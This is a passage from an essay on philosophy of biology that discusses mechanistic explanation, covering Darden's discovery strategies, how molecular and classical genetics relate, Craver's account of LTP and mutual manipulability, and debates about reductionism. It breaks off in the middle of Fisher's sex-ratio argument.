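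Researchers could now combine the two incomplete diagrams into a description of one mechanism. ATP supplies the energy to attach amino acids to transfer RNAs, whose bases form hydrogen bonds with matching bases in the messenger RNA. The ribosome holds neighbouring amino acids in position while a strong covalent bond forms between them.

### Strategies for finding and repairing mechanisms

Darden looked for general lessons in cases like this one, and her *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (2002) describes three strategies for constructing a hypothesis about a mechanism.

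Schema instantiation means choosing a mechanism schema and filling in its details. Biochemists had such a schema for building large molecules, in which the starting materials, with energy and enzymes, form a high-energy intermediate that then forms the product. Hoagland's amino acid joined to AMP fits this schema as the intermediate. But the schema doesn't include a molecule that sets the order of the ingredients without being one of them, so filling it in could not have led anyone to the role of RNA. Watson's 1952 sketch, DNA → RNA → protein, included an RNA step, which researchers eventually filled in with three kinds of RNA.

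Forward chaining means reasoning from one stage of a mechanism to the next, and backward chaining means reasoning to the previous one. According to Darden, the biochemists worked backward from the finished protein. Forming its covalent bonds requires energy, so a high-energy intermediate should come just before they form. The molecular biologists worked forward from the sequence of bases in DNA to a similar sequence in RNA.

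Modular subassembly means combining known types of component. Darden's main example comes from research on bacterial mutation rather than protein synthesis. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which bacteria might produce the mutations they need. It included reverse transcriptase, the enzyme with which retroviruses copy their RNA into DNA, which biologists had discovered in 1970. Later work disproved the proposal. In the discovery of protein synthesis, Darden and Craver identify only two strategies, schema instantiation and chaining. The closest match to modular subassembly in this history is probably Crick's adaptor, which combined enzymes that recognize particular molecules with the base pairing already known from DNA.

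Biologists repaired Watson's scheme roughly as Machamer and colleagues suggest, by locating the faulty stage and changing only that. They kept the order DNA → RNA → protein, but replaced ribosomal RNA with messenger RNA as the template, replaced fitting into holes with hydrogen bonding, and added transfer RNA. Zamecnik's diagram needed only additions because its stages were incomplete, not wrong.

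### Do the strategies guide discovery?

Darden calls her strategies "compiled hindsight" and offers them as advice. She claims that scientists could have used them, whether or not they did, and a history of the discovery can hardly refute that. The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that such reasoning helped.

Hoagland wrote in 1990 that a grand theory "neither substituted for nor guided" the work that led his group to transfer RNA, and Fry agrees. In 1950, Zamecnik still accepted the common view that protein-digesting enzymes can also build proteins by working in reverse. His group did not start by reasoning backward to a high-energy intermediate.

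But the grand theory Hoagland had in mind was Crick's, and backward chaining requires only ordinary biochemistry. Before joining Zamecnik, Hoagland had worked with Fritz Lipmann, an expert on how cells use ATP to activate molecules. This very likely influenced his search for activated amino acids. Darden herself says, though, that the RNA attached to them came as a surprise and that backward chaining did not suggest it.

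Fry goes further and argues that the adaptor hypothesis had little influence on anyone. Crick's note received 54 citations in 65 years, compared with 849 for the 1958 paper by Hoagland and colleagues. But citations are a poor measure of the note's influence, since Crick never published it. Fry also finds no record of an attempt to test the hypothesis, but Chapeville's experiment looks like a direct test. The hypothesis did influence Zamecnik's laboratory in one way, though not usefully. Crick's idea of a tiny adaptor led the researchers there to look for fragments of transfer RNA.

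Another difficulty is that the same strategy can produce both right and wrong answers. Gamow and Crick both reasoned forward from the double helix, but Gamow arrived at holes and Crick at adaptors. They reached different answers because Crick knew what nucleic acids can do, which supports the mechanists' view that scientists need to know about activities as well as entities. But a successful case doesn't show how often the same reasoning fails. Fry thinks Crick's success was exceptional and that most detailed predictions about complex molecular systems have failed.

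Darden compares a scientist looking for a mechanism with an engineer designing one. The comparison works for inventing possible mechanisms, but a biologist has to find the one that cells use, not just one that would work. The most useful strategy for finding it was to locate the doubtful stage. Brenner, Jacob and Meselson knew that the doubt was about what carries a gene's sequence to where proteins form, and they designed an experiment in which the two candidates would end up at different levels of a centrifuge tube.

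## 2005: Mendelian and molecular genetics as studies of successive mechanisms

In *Relations Among Fields*, Darden (2006) argued that Mendelian and molecular genetics discovered different mechanisms, which operate one after another. She first published the argument in a journal in 2005, and supported it with the history of both fields and the way current textbooks present their results. Morgan's group explained segregation and linkage decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and geneticists still use those explanations. In contrast, biochemists and molecular biologists studied protein synthesis at the same time and described a single mechanism.

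### A series of mechanisms

Darden distinguishes these mechanisms by when they operate and by their working entities, whose activities mainly carry out each mechanism. In the mechanisms of Mendelian heredity, the working entities are chromosomes, whose movements separate the two alleles of a pair and independently assort genes in different linkage groups. In the mechanisms of molecular biology, they are longer and shorter segments of DNA, together with related molecules.

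The pea's round allele, A, passes through both kinds of mechanism on its way from a hybrid plant (Aa) to a round seed:

| Stage | Working entities | What happens | Who worked it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before meiosis** | DNA and the enzymes that copy it | The two chains separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner | Molecular biologists |
| **Early meiosis** | Matched chromosomes | They pair up and exchange segments | Cytologists and classical geneticists |
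| **The two divisions of meiosis** | Chromosomes | The members of each pair separate, so half the gametes get A and half get a | Cytologists and classical geneticists |
| **After fertilization** | DNA and the enzymes that copy it | Cells copy their DNA before each division as the embryo grows | Molecular biologists |
| **As the seed develops** | The DNA segment A, messenger RNA, transfer RNA and ribosomes | Cells make the enzyme that helps build starch, and the seed becomes round | Molecular biologists |

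The third row includes segregation. The alleles separate because they are parts of chromosomes that separate, and knowing the base sequences of A and a does not help explain why each goes to half the gametes. Molecular biologists therefore had no gap to fill in the explanation of segregation.

Molecular biologists did fill gaps elsewhere. Baetu's *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories* describes Darden's series in detail. Mendel provided a rough outline of the events that lead from the parents' genotypes to the offspring's traits. Classical geneticists worked out some of these events, explaining segregation by meiosis and recombination by crossing-over. They left others as black boxes, stages they knew must occur but could not describe. Two of these were how alleles replicate and how they determine traits. Once molecular biologists had described DNA replication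 and gene expression, the account was continuous from parents to offspring.

### What the black boxes contained

Replication had bothered geneticists for some time. As Kitcher explains, every classical explanation of a cross assumed that genes replicate. Geneticists thought genes were complicated molecules, but whenever biochemists could determine whether a particular molecule could copy itself, they found that it could not. H. J. Muller, a geneticist who had worked with Morgan, added to the puzzle by pointing out that mutant alleles still replicate even though they no longer function normally. Geneticists had produced many of these alleles by bombarding chromosomes with X-rays, so the alleles seemed to be damaged molecules.

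The double helix solved both problems. Any segment of DNA can serve as a template, and a cell copies a changed base as readily as the original. This explanation works without specifying which segments count as genes, so it doesn't need the bridge statement for "gene" that reductionists had failed to provide.

Mutation was another black box. Geneticists first identified a mutant allele as a piece of chromosome that causes a heritable abnormality. They later found that a rearrangement of neighbouring genes can also cause one, so they needed to know whether the gene itself had changed. Molecular biologists explained such a change as the insertion, deletion or substitution of nucleotides. They also found mutations that breeders could not have noticed, because several codons can specify the same amino acid.

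Kitcher's example of gene expression is sickle-cell anaemia. A single changed nucleotide alters the sixth amino acid in two of haemoglobin's four chains. When the altered molecules release their oxygen, they join into long fibres. These make red blood cells rigid, and the rigid cells can block narrow blood vessels. People with one normal allele have enough normal haemoglobin to delay fibre formation, which explains why the disease is recessive.

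### Reduction, replacement and explanatory extension

Kitcher used this last example to define explanatory extension. One theory extends another in this sense if it can derive a premise that the other uses in solving its problems. The central problems of classical genetics concern pedigrees: given the traits of several generations, a geneticist tries to explain them or to predict the next generation. The solution starts from a hypothesis with four parts:

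1. How many genes are involved, and how many alleles each has.
2. Which genotypes produce which traits.
3. Where the genes are on the chromosomes, and how the chromosomes pass to gametes.
4. Which genotype each individual has.

The geneticist then calculates what offspring to expect. For sickle-cell anaemia, molecular biologists can derive the second part from the structure of the alleles, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

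Baetu describes Darden's account as a mechanistic version of Kitcher's explanatory extension, and the two accounts agree about most cases. Kitcher connects patterns of reasoning by deriving a premise of one from the other, whereas Darden connects mechanisms in time and so doesn't need to reconstruct biologists' explanations as arguments. Her account also treats replication and gene expression alike, while Kitcher counts only gene expression as explanatory extension. In a 1984 footnote, Kitcher had complained that Darden and Maull relied on unexplained terms such as "field", "level" and "mechanism". By 2005 Darden could answer at least part of this complaint with the definition of mechanism from 2000.

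Darden's series is less effective against reduction. A reductionist can accept every row of the table and point out that chromosomes consist of molecules, so their movements must have a molecular explanation too. Even if one mechanism operates before another, both might be derived from chemistry. Darden's main objection is again that reduction misdescribes what biologists do.

Kitcher offers a more direct objection. He explains the transmission of genes by the fact that meiosis is a PS-process, one in which a force separates paired things so that one member of each pair goes to each descendant. Magnets that someone pulls apart and drops into two boxes would also go through a PS-process, and the same reasoning about probabilities would apply to them. A molecular description would list the bonds that break in a pea cell without revealing what meiosis has in common with other PS-processes, which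 can involve different bonds and forces. This is a good reason to keep the cytological explanation, but it doesn't show that the molecular one explains nothing. Someone who wants to know why chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, as in Bridges's flies, may well need the molecular details.

Replacement is the view that molecular biology has superseded classical genetics. Baetu cites the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who wrote in 1997 that classical genetics is a useful instrument but "fundamentally flawed", and that molecular biology helps to explain where Mendel's laws go wrong. Baetu replies that classical geneticists had already corrected those laws when they discovered linkage and recombination. Darden's series also counts against replacement. If molecular biology had replaced the classical account of segregation, biologists should have found some other mechanism doing what chromosomes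 were supposed to do, and they have not. Replacement is more plausible for the classical gene, since biologists abandoned Morgan's idea of a single unit of function, mutation and recombination.

Darden and Kitcher both have to deal with traits more complex than sickle-cell anaemia. Kitcher describes a mutation that affects limb growth. The mutant gene produces a faulty protein, which changes the shape of certain cells. Cells that normally touch no longer do, so a chemical signal fails to pass between them, and other genes stay switched off. Here a fact about tissue, the gap between the cells, explains a fact about molecules, the inactivity of those genes. Kitcher concluded that molecular genetics cannot extend classical genetics without embryology. The last row of Darden's series has the same limitation, because the steps between a protein and a trait often involve cells and tissues.

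### When molecular details correct a pedigree

Baetu argues that molecular biology sometimes changes the explanations of classical genetics, which it would not do if it only filled in what they left out. He calls such changes explanatory interference. His main example is Huntington's disease, a brain disorder caused by a dominant allele. He reports that about 5% of people who inherit the allele never develop the disease, and that the others have it to varying degrees. Classical geneticists said that the allele had incomplete "penetrance" and variable "expressivity", terms that label the variation without explaining it.

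Molecular biologists found that the gene contains a repeated codon, CAG. Normal versions have fewer than 27 repeats, and versions with 36 or more can cause the disease. Nerve cells decay faster in people with more repeats. Geneticists therefore had to replace the single disease allele in their pedigrees with a series of alleles. Baetu stresses that nobody fully understood how the repeats cause the disease. The molecular data improved the description of the genotype but left most of the mechanism between gene and trait unknown.

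He goes too far in saying that this does away with penetrance, because some people with 36 to 39 repeats develop the disease and others don't. But his case is strengthened by the finding that the repeats can increase in number when a father forms sperm, so a healthy man with slightly fewer than 36 can have a child with the disease. Predictions from that family's pedigree will be wrong if they're based on the assumption that alleles pass on unchanged.

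Baetu's other example is Marfan syndrome, Loeys–Dietz syndrome and the Ehlers–Danlos syndromes, which doctors have often confused. They have similar symptoms but involve different genes, and Baetu expects them to need different treatments. Confusing them can also affect predictions about descendants. Suppose a person inherits a dominant Marfan allele from one parent and a dominant Loeys–Dietz allele from the other, and has children with an unaffected partner. The two alleles belong to genes on different chromosomes, so a quarter of the children should inherit neither. Someone who thought they were alleles of the same gene would predict that every child inherits one or the other.

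A fruit fly geneticist could have discovered this difference with crosses. Morgan reported in 1911 that white-eyed and pink-eyed flies can have red-eyed offspring, which shows that the two recessive mutations are in different genes. Human geneticists cannot arrange such crosses, and families are usually too small to reveal the proportions, so they depend more on molecular evidence.

To reconcile these cases with Darden's series, Baetu distinguishes three ways of filling in a mechanism schema:

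- *Inter-theoretical:* Scientists open a black box in the general schema, as molecular biologists did for replication.
- *Intra-theoretical:* Geneticists apply the classical schema to a particular trait with classical methods, such as crosses.
- *Cross-theoretical:* Geneticists apply the classical schema to a particular trait with the help of molecular data, such as the number of CAG repeats.

Explanatory extension concerns the general schema and interference concerns particular traits, so both can occur. In Baetu's view, neither is reduction, because geneticists have not translated terms such as "segregation" into molecular language and have no reason to.

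The distinction is useful, but Baetu's disagreement with Kitcher is smaller than he suggests. The Huntington's disease example changes the list of alleles, their effects and the genotypes of family members, which are parts 1, 2 and 4 of Kitcher's genetic hypothesis. Kitcher allowed geneticists to revise what such hypotheses may contain. But he denied that molecular detail improves the explanation of why genes on different chromosomes assort independently, and none of Baetu's examples concerns that explanation.

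### Craver's account of integration

Darden's series also leaves out cases where one mechanism is part of another and both operate at the same time. For example, crossing-over happens between whole chromosomes during meiosis. In the molecular part of this mechanism, an enzyme called Spo11 cuts both chains of a DNA molecule, and the broken DNA links up with that of the matched chromosome. Darden's former co-author Carl Craver used examples from neuroscience to develop an account that suits such cases.

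Craver (2005) argues in *Beyond reduction* that fields integrate their research by adding constraints to a description of one mechanism, which may have several levels. A constraint is a finding that rules out some of the ways the mechanism might work. Povich explains in *Model-based Cognitive Neuroscience* that constraints can concern the mechanism's components, their interactions, or their organization in space and time. *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms* proposes that constraints also apply to scientists' representations of the mechanism, a view that makes it easier to analyse how researchers combine results based on different idealizations.

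Craver's case is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after rapid, repeated stimulation. Synapses are the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. Many neuroscientists think LTP helps animals remember how to get around. They have studied it mostly in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and several fields have contributed constraints:

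| Kind of constraint | Finding | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | A patient known as H.M. could no longer remember new facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides | Psychological tests |
| **Connections** | Signals pass through the hippocampus along a loop with three sets of synapses | Anatomy |
| **Timing** | The strengthening can last for hours, days or weeks | Electrical recording |
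| **Activity** | It occurs only if the sending and the receiving cell are active together | Electrical stimulation and recording |
| **Parts** | It depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein in the receiving cell's membrane | Biochemistry and molecular biology |

The evidence for the fourth row came partly from experiments in which researchers held the receiving cell's voltage steady during the rapid stimulation, and no LTP followed. The molecular mechanism explains this result. Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, outlines it, with the warning that much of it was controversial:

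1. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors and opens a pore in each.
2. If the receiving cell is at rest, magnesium ions block the pore. If it is depolarized, they drift out and calcium ions enter.
3. The calcium starts a series of reactions that make the cell more sensitive to glutamate, probably by adding or altering receptors of another type, called AMPA receptors.
4. Over a longer period, the cell makes proteins that may change the shape of the synapse.

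A receptor that needs both glutamate and depolarization responds only when both cells are active. This explains the constraint found by electrical recording, and that constraint had helped researchers identify the receptor.

### How LTP became part of a memory mechanism

Craver (2003), in *The Making of a Memory Mechanism*, shows that physiologists had been strengthening hippocampal synapses with rapid stimulation since the 1950s, at first just as a laboratory tool. They studied the hippocampus because of its role in epilepsy and because it was convenient for experiments. Terje Lømo reported the effect in 1966, before he met Tim Bliss. Textbooks often describe this history as a search for the physical basis of memory, which Craver shows is largely wrong. In one such account, Bliss and Lømo set out to learn whether synapses in the hippocampus could store information, and found LTP in 1973.

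According to Povich, Craver concluded from this that anatomists who stained cells and physiologists who recorded from them had combined their findings at a single level, without trying to explain memory. On this account, integration between levels began when researchers proposed that LTP is a component of a memory mechanism.

In the 1960s, some researchers claimed instead that the strengthening of synapses is identical to learning, and others that it is only a model of learning. If this strengthening, known as long-term potentiation (LTP), were identical to learning, an animal with normal LTP could not fail to learn. If LTP is a component of the learning mechanism, the animal can fail because something else in the mechanism is broken. LTP also occurs in many other parts of the brain, where it may contribute to something other than spatial memory. These points favour the view of LTP as a component,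 though a reductionist could reply by identifying spatial memory with LTP in particular synapses together with whatever else the mechanism needs.

Craver describes the mechanism of spatial memory as having roughly four levels. At the top, a mouse finds its way through a maze. One level down, its hippocampus forms a map of the surroundings. Below that, synapses undergo long-term potentiation, and at the bottom, molecules bind, change shape and let ions through.

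### Testing whether something is a component

Many things happen in a mouse's brain while it explores a maze, and not all of them help it remember the way. Craver's 2002 paper describes experiments in which researchers intervene at one level and observe another. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, he turned the combination of two such experiments into a test called mutual manipulability. An activity of some part is a component in a mechanism for what the whole does if:

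1. the part belongs to the whole,
2. some intervention on the part's activity changes what the whole does, and
3. some intervention on what the whole does changes the part's activity.

Craver presented this as a sufficient condition. If neither kind of intervention has any effect, the part is irrelevant, and if only one does, the test is inconclusive.

In 1996, several laboratories reported intervening on a part of the mechanism by deleting a gene for the NMDA receptor in only one region of the mouse hippocampus. These mice had no LTP there, their spatial maps were distorted, and they swam at random in a pool where normal mice learn to find a hidden platform. In a later experiment, changing the proportions of the receptor's subtypes improved spatial memory under some conditions.

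In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky had intervened in the other direction by letting rats move around a maze and recording from cells in the hippocampus. Some cells fired only when the rat was in a particular place and facing a particular way. With enough of these "place cells", later researchers could work out a rat's path from the recordings alone.

Each kind of experiment makes up for a weakness in the other. Place cells might fire because of something that also guides the rat, without contributing to navigation. A mouse without the receptor might do badly because it swims or sees poorly. A part is less likely to pass both tests by accident.

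But these two sets of experiments do not fully test LTP. The recordings from place cells show that navigation changes how cells fire, not that it strengthens their synapses. Evidence for strengthening came in 2006 from a different task than finding a platform. Jonathan Whitlock and colleagues trained rats to avoid a place where they had received a shock, and found LTP-like changes in the hippocampus. Craver noted that some neuroscientists doubted the link between LTP and memory, or thought that LTP occurs only under artificial conditions.

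The test seems to wrongly count the heart as a component of a mouse's spatial memory, because stopping the heart ends the mouse's navigation and swimming through a maze speeds the heart up. One can reasonably reply that stopping the heart disrupts everything the mouse does, whereas a component of spatial memory should have more specific effects. But this reply adds a judgement about specificity to the original three conditions.

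### Why the levels are local

Craver kept the rule from the 2000 paper that only a mechanism's components are at a lower level than the whole. In the mechanism of spatial memory, a calcium ion is three levels below the mouse. Nobody can say whether a calcium ion in the sea is above or below the mouse, because the two share no mechanism. Levels don't depend on size either. An NMDA receptor is more than ten thousand times as heavy as a calcium ion, but both are at the bottom level of the spatial memory mechanism.

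If levels exist only within mechanisms, the sciences have no fixed order from lower to higher, so nobody can reduce them one after another down to physics. Fields instead become integrated one phenomenon at a time, which Craver called a mosaic unity in *Explaining the Brain*. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this unity as a looser integration, in which theories constrain one another without one having to reduce to another. The reviewer also objects that Craver cannot treat mechanisms as real causes and still stop at higher levels for convenience. Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, prefers a "flat" unity based on recurring patterns of explanation instead of levels.

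Craver's test also helps clarify what Darden meant by a working entity. A gene is part of a chromosome, but changing its base sequence normally does not affect whether half the gametes receive it. The gene is therefore not a component in the mechanism of segregation, whereas the chromosome is. The mouse's t-allele is an exception, because its sequence does affect how many sperm carry it. To explain that effect, a biologist has to treat a segment of DNA as a working entity in a mechanism of transmission.

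## Whether explaining by mechanisms is itself a kind of reduction

A biologist has to turn from chromosomes to DNA to explain why a male mouse with one t-allele can pass it to nearly all of his offspring. Many people would call that step a reduction. The mechanists rejected Nagel's model of reduction, but several critics think the mechanists gave up only the derivation of laws and kept the rest of reductionism.

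Theory reduction means deriving the laws of one theory from those of another, while reductive explanation means explaining what a whole does by its parts and their arrangement. Each can occur without the other. Galileo's law of falling bodies can be derived, to a close approximation, from Newton's mechanics without describing the parts of a falling stone. Biologists explained how the lac operon works almost entirely in terms of its parts, without having to derive a theory's laws.

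Mechanists do give reductive explanations. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls their approach "somewhat reductive" and notes that Craver acknowledges this. Whether to call them reductionists is therefore partly a question about a word. But reductionists often make further claims, and some of the disagreements about these are real:

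| Claim | Do mechanists accept it? |
|---|---|
| The organized parts of a whole explain what it does | Yes |
| The laws of one theory follow from another theory and bridge statements | Not as an account of biology |
| A whole causes nothing beyond what its organized parts cause | They disagree, and critics say they must |
| The explanation with the smallest parts is always the best | Mostly no |

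### Flies, mice and molecules

In *Reductionism Redux*, Rosenberg (1997) argued against philosophers such as Kitcher and Elliott Sober, who accept that organisms are wholly physical but think that facts about cells sometimes best explain what molecules do. In Kitcher's limb mutation example, a gap between cells explains why certain genes stay off. The mechanists also explain some parts by their place in a larger whole, though Rosenberg was not writing about them.

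Rosenberg took his evidence from the fruit fly embryo. Cells beside the unfertilized egg supply its front end with messenger RNA from the gene *bicoid*. After fertilization, the egg makes protein from this RNA, and the protein spreads towards the rear, becoming scarcer with distance. Its concentration controls about 25 other genes, whose proteins divide the embryo into segments and switch on further genes. Walter Gehring's group showed in 1995 that activating a single gene, *eyeless*, can make eyes grow on a fly's wings, legs and antennae. Gehring estimated that about 2,500 of the fly's roughly 17,000 genes help to build an eye, and that *eyeless* directly or indirectly controls all of them. Rosenberg thought such results supported the developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert, who had asked whether one could compute an embryo from the DNA, RNA and proteins in the egg.

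The fly results are weaker support than they look, because *eyeless* starts a process in cells that are already highly organized. Rosenberg himself compares switching on a gene to striking a match, which lights only if other conditions hold. Wolpert thought the computation might be feasible if biologists could describe cell behaviour in a way that left out much of the detail, but that description would still be at the level of cells.

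Rosenberg's philosophical argument doesn't depend on flies. Suppose a gap between two cells stops a signal from passing. The arrangement of the cells' molecules is already enough to stop it. If the gap also stopped the signal by some power of its own, the effect would have two independent causes, which is hard to believe. If the gap has no such power, the molecules alone stop the signal. One could object that the gap explains more to people who cannot follow the molecular details, but Rosenberg replies that this is a fact about people and not about limbs. In 2015, Rosenberg argued that the mechanists themselves endanger the independence of sciences such as biology and psychology, because they look for the causes that make a difference in a mechanism, then in its components, then in the components' components.

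In a 2003 book, John Bickle defended what he called a "ruthlessly reductive" account of neuroscience. In his view, neuroscientists reduce a psychological capacity when they define it by behaviour in some task, interfere with a molecule and find that the behaviour changes. *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan 2009) examines one of his examples, a 2000 study of whether mice recognize an individual they have met before. Seven mice lacked two forms of CREB, a protein that switches on genes, and seven were normal. Each adult spent two minutes with an unfamiliar young mouse and met it again 24 hours later. Unlike the normal mice, the mutants inspected the young mouse as much as they had the first time. The experimenters concluded that the mutants had not formed a long-term memory of it. Bickle holds that such molecular events, together with the circuits that lead from the affected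 cells to the muscles, "directly explain the behavioral data".

Craver could accept every detail of this experiment. It resembles the deletion of the NMDA receptor, which he treats as half of a test for components. The experiment shows that CREB matters to the behaviour, but not what CREB does between the first meeting and the second. Bickle also concedes much of what the mechanists want when he mentions circuits, because a circuit is an arrangement of cells.

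### One cause under two descriptions

In *Causation at different levels*, Fazekas and Kertész (2011) argue from the mechanists' own premises. If a mechanism explains what a whole does, the whole must do the same thing as its organized parts. "Lactose makes the cell produce the enzyme" and "allolactose releases the repressor, and the cell copies the genes" must then describe one causal connection. To show this, a mechanist needs statements that link the causal terms of the two descriptions, which brings back something like Nagel's bridge statements. Fazekas and Kertész conclude that mechanists can claim no more independence for higher levels than ordinary reductionists can.

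In a later paper, Fazekas and Kertesz, in *Are Higher Mechanistic Levels Causally Autonomous?*, distinguish three arguments that mechanists can use in reply. Examples from earlier cases show what each amounts to:

- *Context.* What a part does depends on conditions outside it. Whether the lac repressor leaves the operator depends on the sugar around the bacterium.
- *Organization.* Parts together do what they would not do in another arrangement. Bacteria with two copies of the lac region behaved differently when the same alleles were in different positions.
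- *Constraint.* The structure of the whole limits what its parts can do. A membrane keeps sodium ions out of a nerve cell until a channel opens.

Fazekas and Kertesz question the arguments from context and organization. They then use one of Bechtel's own case studies to argue that constraints don't establish causal independence either.

The role of context and organization shows that a bare list of parts is not an explanation. This is a weaker objection to a reductionist who also includes the parts' arrangement and surroundings, since a membrane, a sugar solution and the order of genes along DNA are molecular facts too. Fazekas and Kertesz therefore seem to be right about causes. But the identity they insist on also helps the mechanists against Rosenberg. If the gap between two cells is identical to an arrangement of molecules, the blocked signal has one cause with two descriptions, and Rosenberg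 cannot object that it has two causes. This fits Craver's view that levels of mechanisms are "more or less innocuous".

The bridge statements are also narrower than the ones Schaffner needed. They connect a description of one mechanism with a description of its parts, and don't have to cover every case of dominance in every organism.

### Quarter-neurons

Accepting that two descriptions pick out the same cause does not settle which of them explains better. Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists have no rule for deciding this. Her example is a nerve cell's capacity to release signalling chemicals at one end when it receives them at the other. She compares four models, each of which describes organized parts that change in regular ways and connect the input to the output:

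| Model | How the cell works, according to the model | What seems wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Chemicals open channels, sodium enters, depolarization spreads, calcium enters at the far end, and the cell releases its own chemicals | Nothing |
| **Vibration** | The arriving chemicals make the membrane vibrate; then calcium enters and release follows | The vibration is a side effect |
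| **Quarter-neuron** | The cell consists of four chunks, and each changes the state of the next | The chunks are arbitrary |
| **Atomic** | Each atom moves according to the laws of physics | The detail is far too fine |

Ruling out the vibration model requires an account of causation. Machamer and like-minded philosophers say that causes act through activities, but they don't say what activities have in common, and James Bogen thinks no informative general answer exists. Franklin-Hall objects that this amounts to accepting whatever competent scientists call a cause. Craver instead borrows Woodward's account, on which something is a cause if changing it would change the effect. Preventing the vibration alone would leave the release as it was, so the model fails. Franklin-Hall finds this reasonable but says that it contributes nothing distinctively mechanistic. This objection is to the mechanists'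 originality, and their explanations may still be good.

The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Craver requires that researchers can detect a component with different kinds of device and use it to change other things, that it exists under normal conditions, and that it has a stable set of properties. Quarter-neurons pass all of these tests. Franklin-Hall tries to strengthen the stability test by requiring a component to keep its relevant properties in all the conditions in which the mechanism works. A sodium channel meets this requirement, but so does a quarter-neuron, which passes the signal along for as long as the whole cell does. Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude quarter-neurons either, because altering a quarter alters the release, and stimulating the cell alters the quarter. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich revised that test so that a component is roughly whatever lies causally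 between a mechanism's input and its output, which still includes quarter-neurons.

As for the atomic model, Bechtel says that there is usually no incentive to decompose a mechanism further once one knows how its components behave and are organized. Franklin-Hall asks why not, since if opening a black box improves an explanation, opening the boxes inside it should improve it further. She argues that unless the mechanists can say what is wrong with decomposing further, their own reasoning leads down to physics.

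The mechanists have a better answer on quarter-neurons than she allows. The standard model predicts what will happen if someone blocks the sodium channels or removes the calcium, while the quarter-neuron model cannot represent either experiment. One could therefore prefer whichever model predicts the effects of more interventions, but by that standard the atomic model would be best. Woodward has suggested a reason to stop before the atomic level, which he calls conditional irrelevance: once one knows which channels are open, the exact positions of their atoms make almost no further difference to the current. But the same reasoning can favour the quarter-neurons, because once one knows that the first quarter has passed on the signal, the state of its channels makes no further difference to the release.

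These two rules conflict, so a researcher has to balance them according to what needs explaining. Someone studying a local anaesthetic that blocks sodium channels needs the channels in the model, while someone simulating a million cells may need to know only which of them fire. So Rosenberg is partly right that the best level depends on people's interests. But once someone has chosen a question, facts about the cell determine which details affect the answer.

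### Whether laboratories study the same thing

Craver's account of integration assumes that researchers in different laboratories contribute findings about one phenomenon. Sullivan doubts this even for a single field. She compares experiments on the role of ERK, an enzyme that passes on signals inside cells, in LTP at one set of synapses in slices of hippocampus. The researchers used quite different ways of producing the LTP:

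| Year | Stimulation | Total pulses |
|---|---|---|
| **1996** | Three sets, ten minutes apart, each with two one-second trains at 100 pulses per second | 600 |
| **2000** | Two pulses per second, while a current depolarized the receiving cell | 100 |
| **2001** | Ten short bursts of four pulses, three times over | 120 |
| **2001** | Ten minutes of a drug that acts on adrenaline receptors, then ten pulses per second | 150 |
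| **2003** | Three protocols, one with rapid trains, one with slow pulses and one with bursts | 200, 150 and 120 |

Different patterns of stimulation activate ERK differently. Sullivan concludes that different laboratories may be studying different mechanisms, or even different phenomena, under the same name. If so, a finding about timing from one laboratory need not constrain the mechanism another is studying.

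She makes the same point against Bickle. A second laboratory studying social recognition memory used another strain of mice, let the mice meet for four minutes instead of two, and tested memory by presenting the familiar young mouse together with a new one. An intervention in the first laboratory explains that laboratory's data, but Bickle has given no account of how such local results add up to a reduction of memory in mice, let alone in people.

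Sullivan expects this variety to last because experimenters have conflicting aims. Strong, simple stimulation makes it easier to tell which hypothesis about the laboratory effect is right, but more natural stimulation makes the answer more likely to hold outside the laboratory. Researchers weigh these aims differently, and nothing discourages them from doing so.

A mechanist might answer that variety is a strength. The review of Craver's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with him that a conclusion is best supported when different techniques support it. But techniques can confirm one another's results only if they bear on the same thing, which Sullivan questions. A better reply is that researchers can investigate whether they do, as the 2003 study did by using three protocols in one laboratory. If ERK plays different roles in the three protocols, neuroscientists can divide LTP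 into several phenomena, much as geneticists separated Marfan syndrome from Loeys–Dietz syndrome. Integration would then be possible for each form of LTP, though Craver would need to describe several mosaics instead of one.

Sullivan also wrote that consistency across protocols was not a goal of LTP research. Some neuroscientists working on other topics have since made it one. In 2021 the International Brain Laboratory reported training 140 mice on the same visual task in seven laboratories, using standard equipment and procedures. The mice learned at different speeds, but once they were fully trained, their behaviour did not differ significantly between laboratories. This shows that laboratories can agree on a protocol, but it doesn't help with results that neuroscientists have already obtained in incompatible ways.

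Levy thinks mosaic unity would not be enough even if neuroscientists achieved it, because each phenomenon could have a well-integrated explanation that had nothing in common with the others. He would like neuroscientists to find recurring patterns of explanation, including canonical neural computations. A standard example is normalization, in which a cell's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of cells. With a constant of 10, a cell that receives 10 units out of a total of 20 gives a response of 10/30, or 0.33. If every input doubles, the response rises only to 20/50, or 0.40, so it depends more on the cell's share of the total input than on the absolute amount the cell receives. Researchers have found this pattern in the smell system of fruit flies and the visual cortex of mammals, which have very different cells.

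Levy finds mosaic unity too weak as a goal for neuroscientists, while Sullivan finds it too strong as an account of what their experiments have so far supported, so the two views need not conflict. Levy offers his own view only as a working hypothesis.

### Sex ratios and nerve impulses

Some explanations in biology seem to describe no mechanism. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why so many species produce about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If males are rarer, each male has more children on average than each female does.

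Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 200 children. The average male has 10 and the average female 2.5, so a parent in the previous generation who had only sons got four times as many grandchildren per child as one who had only daughters. Any heritable tendency to have sons will spread. In general, if a fraction x of the population is male and a parent has a fraction m of sons, the expected number of grandchildren per child is proportional to

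m/x + (1 − m)/(1 − x)

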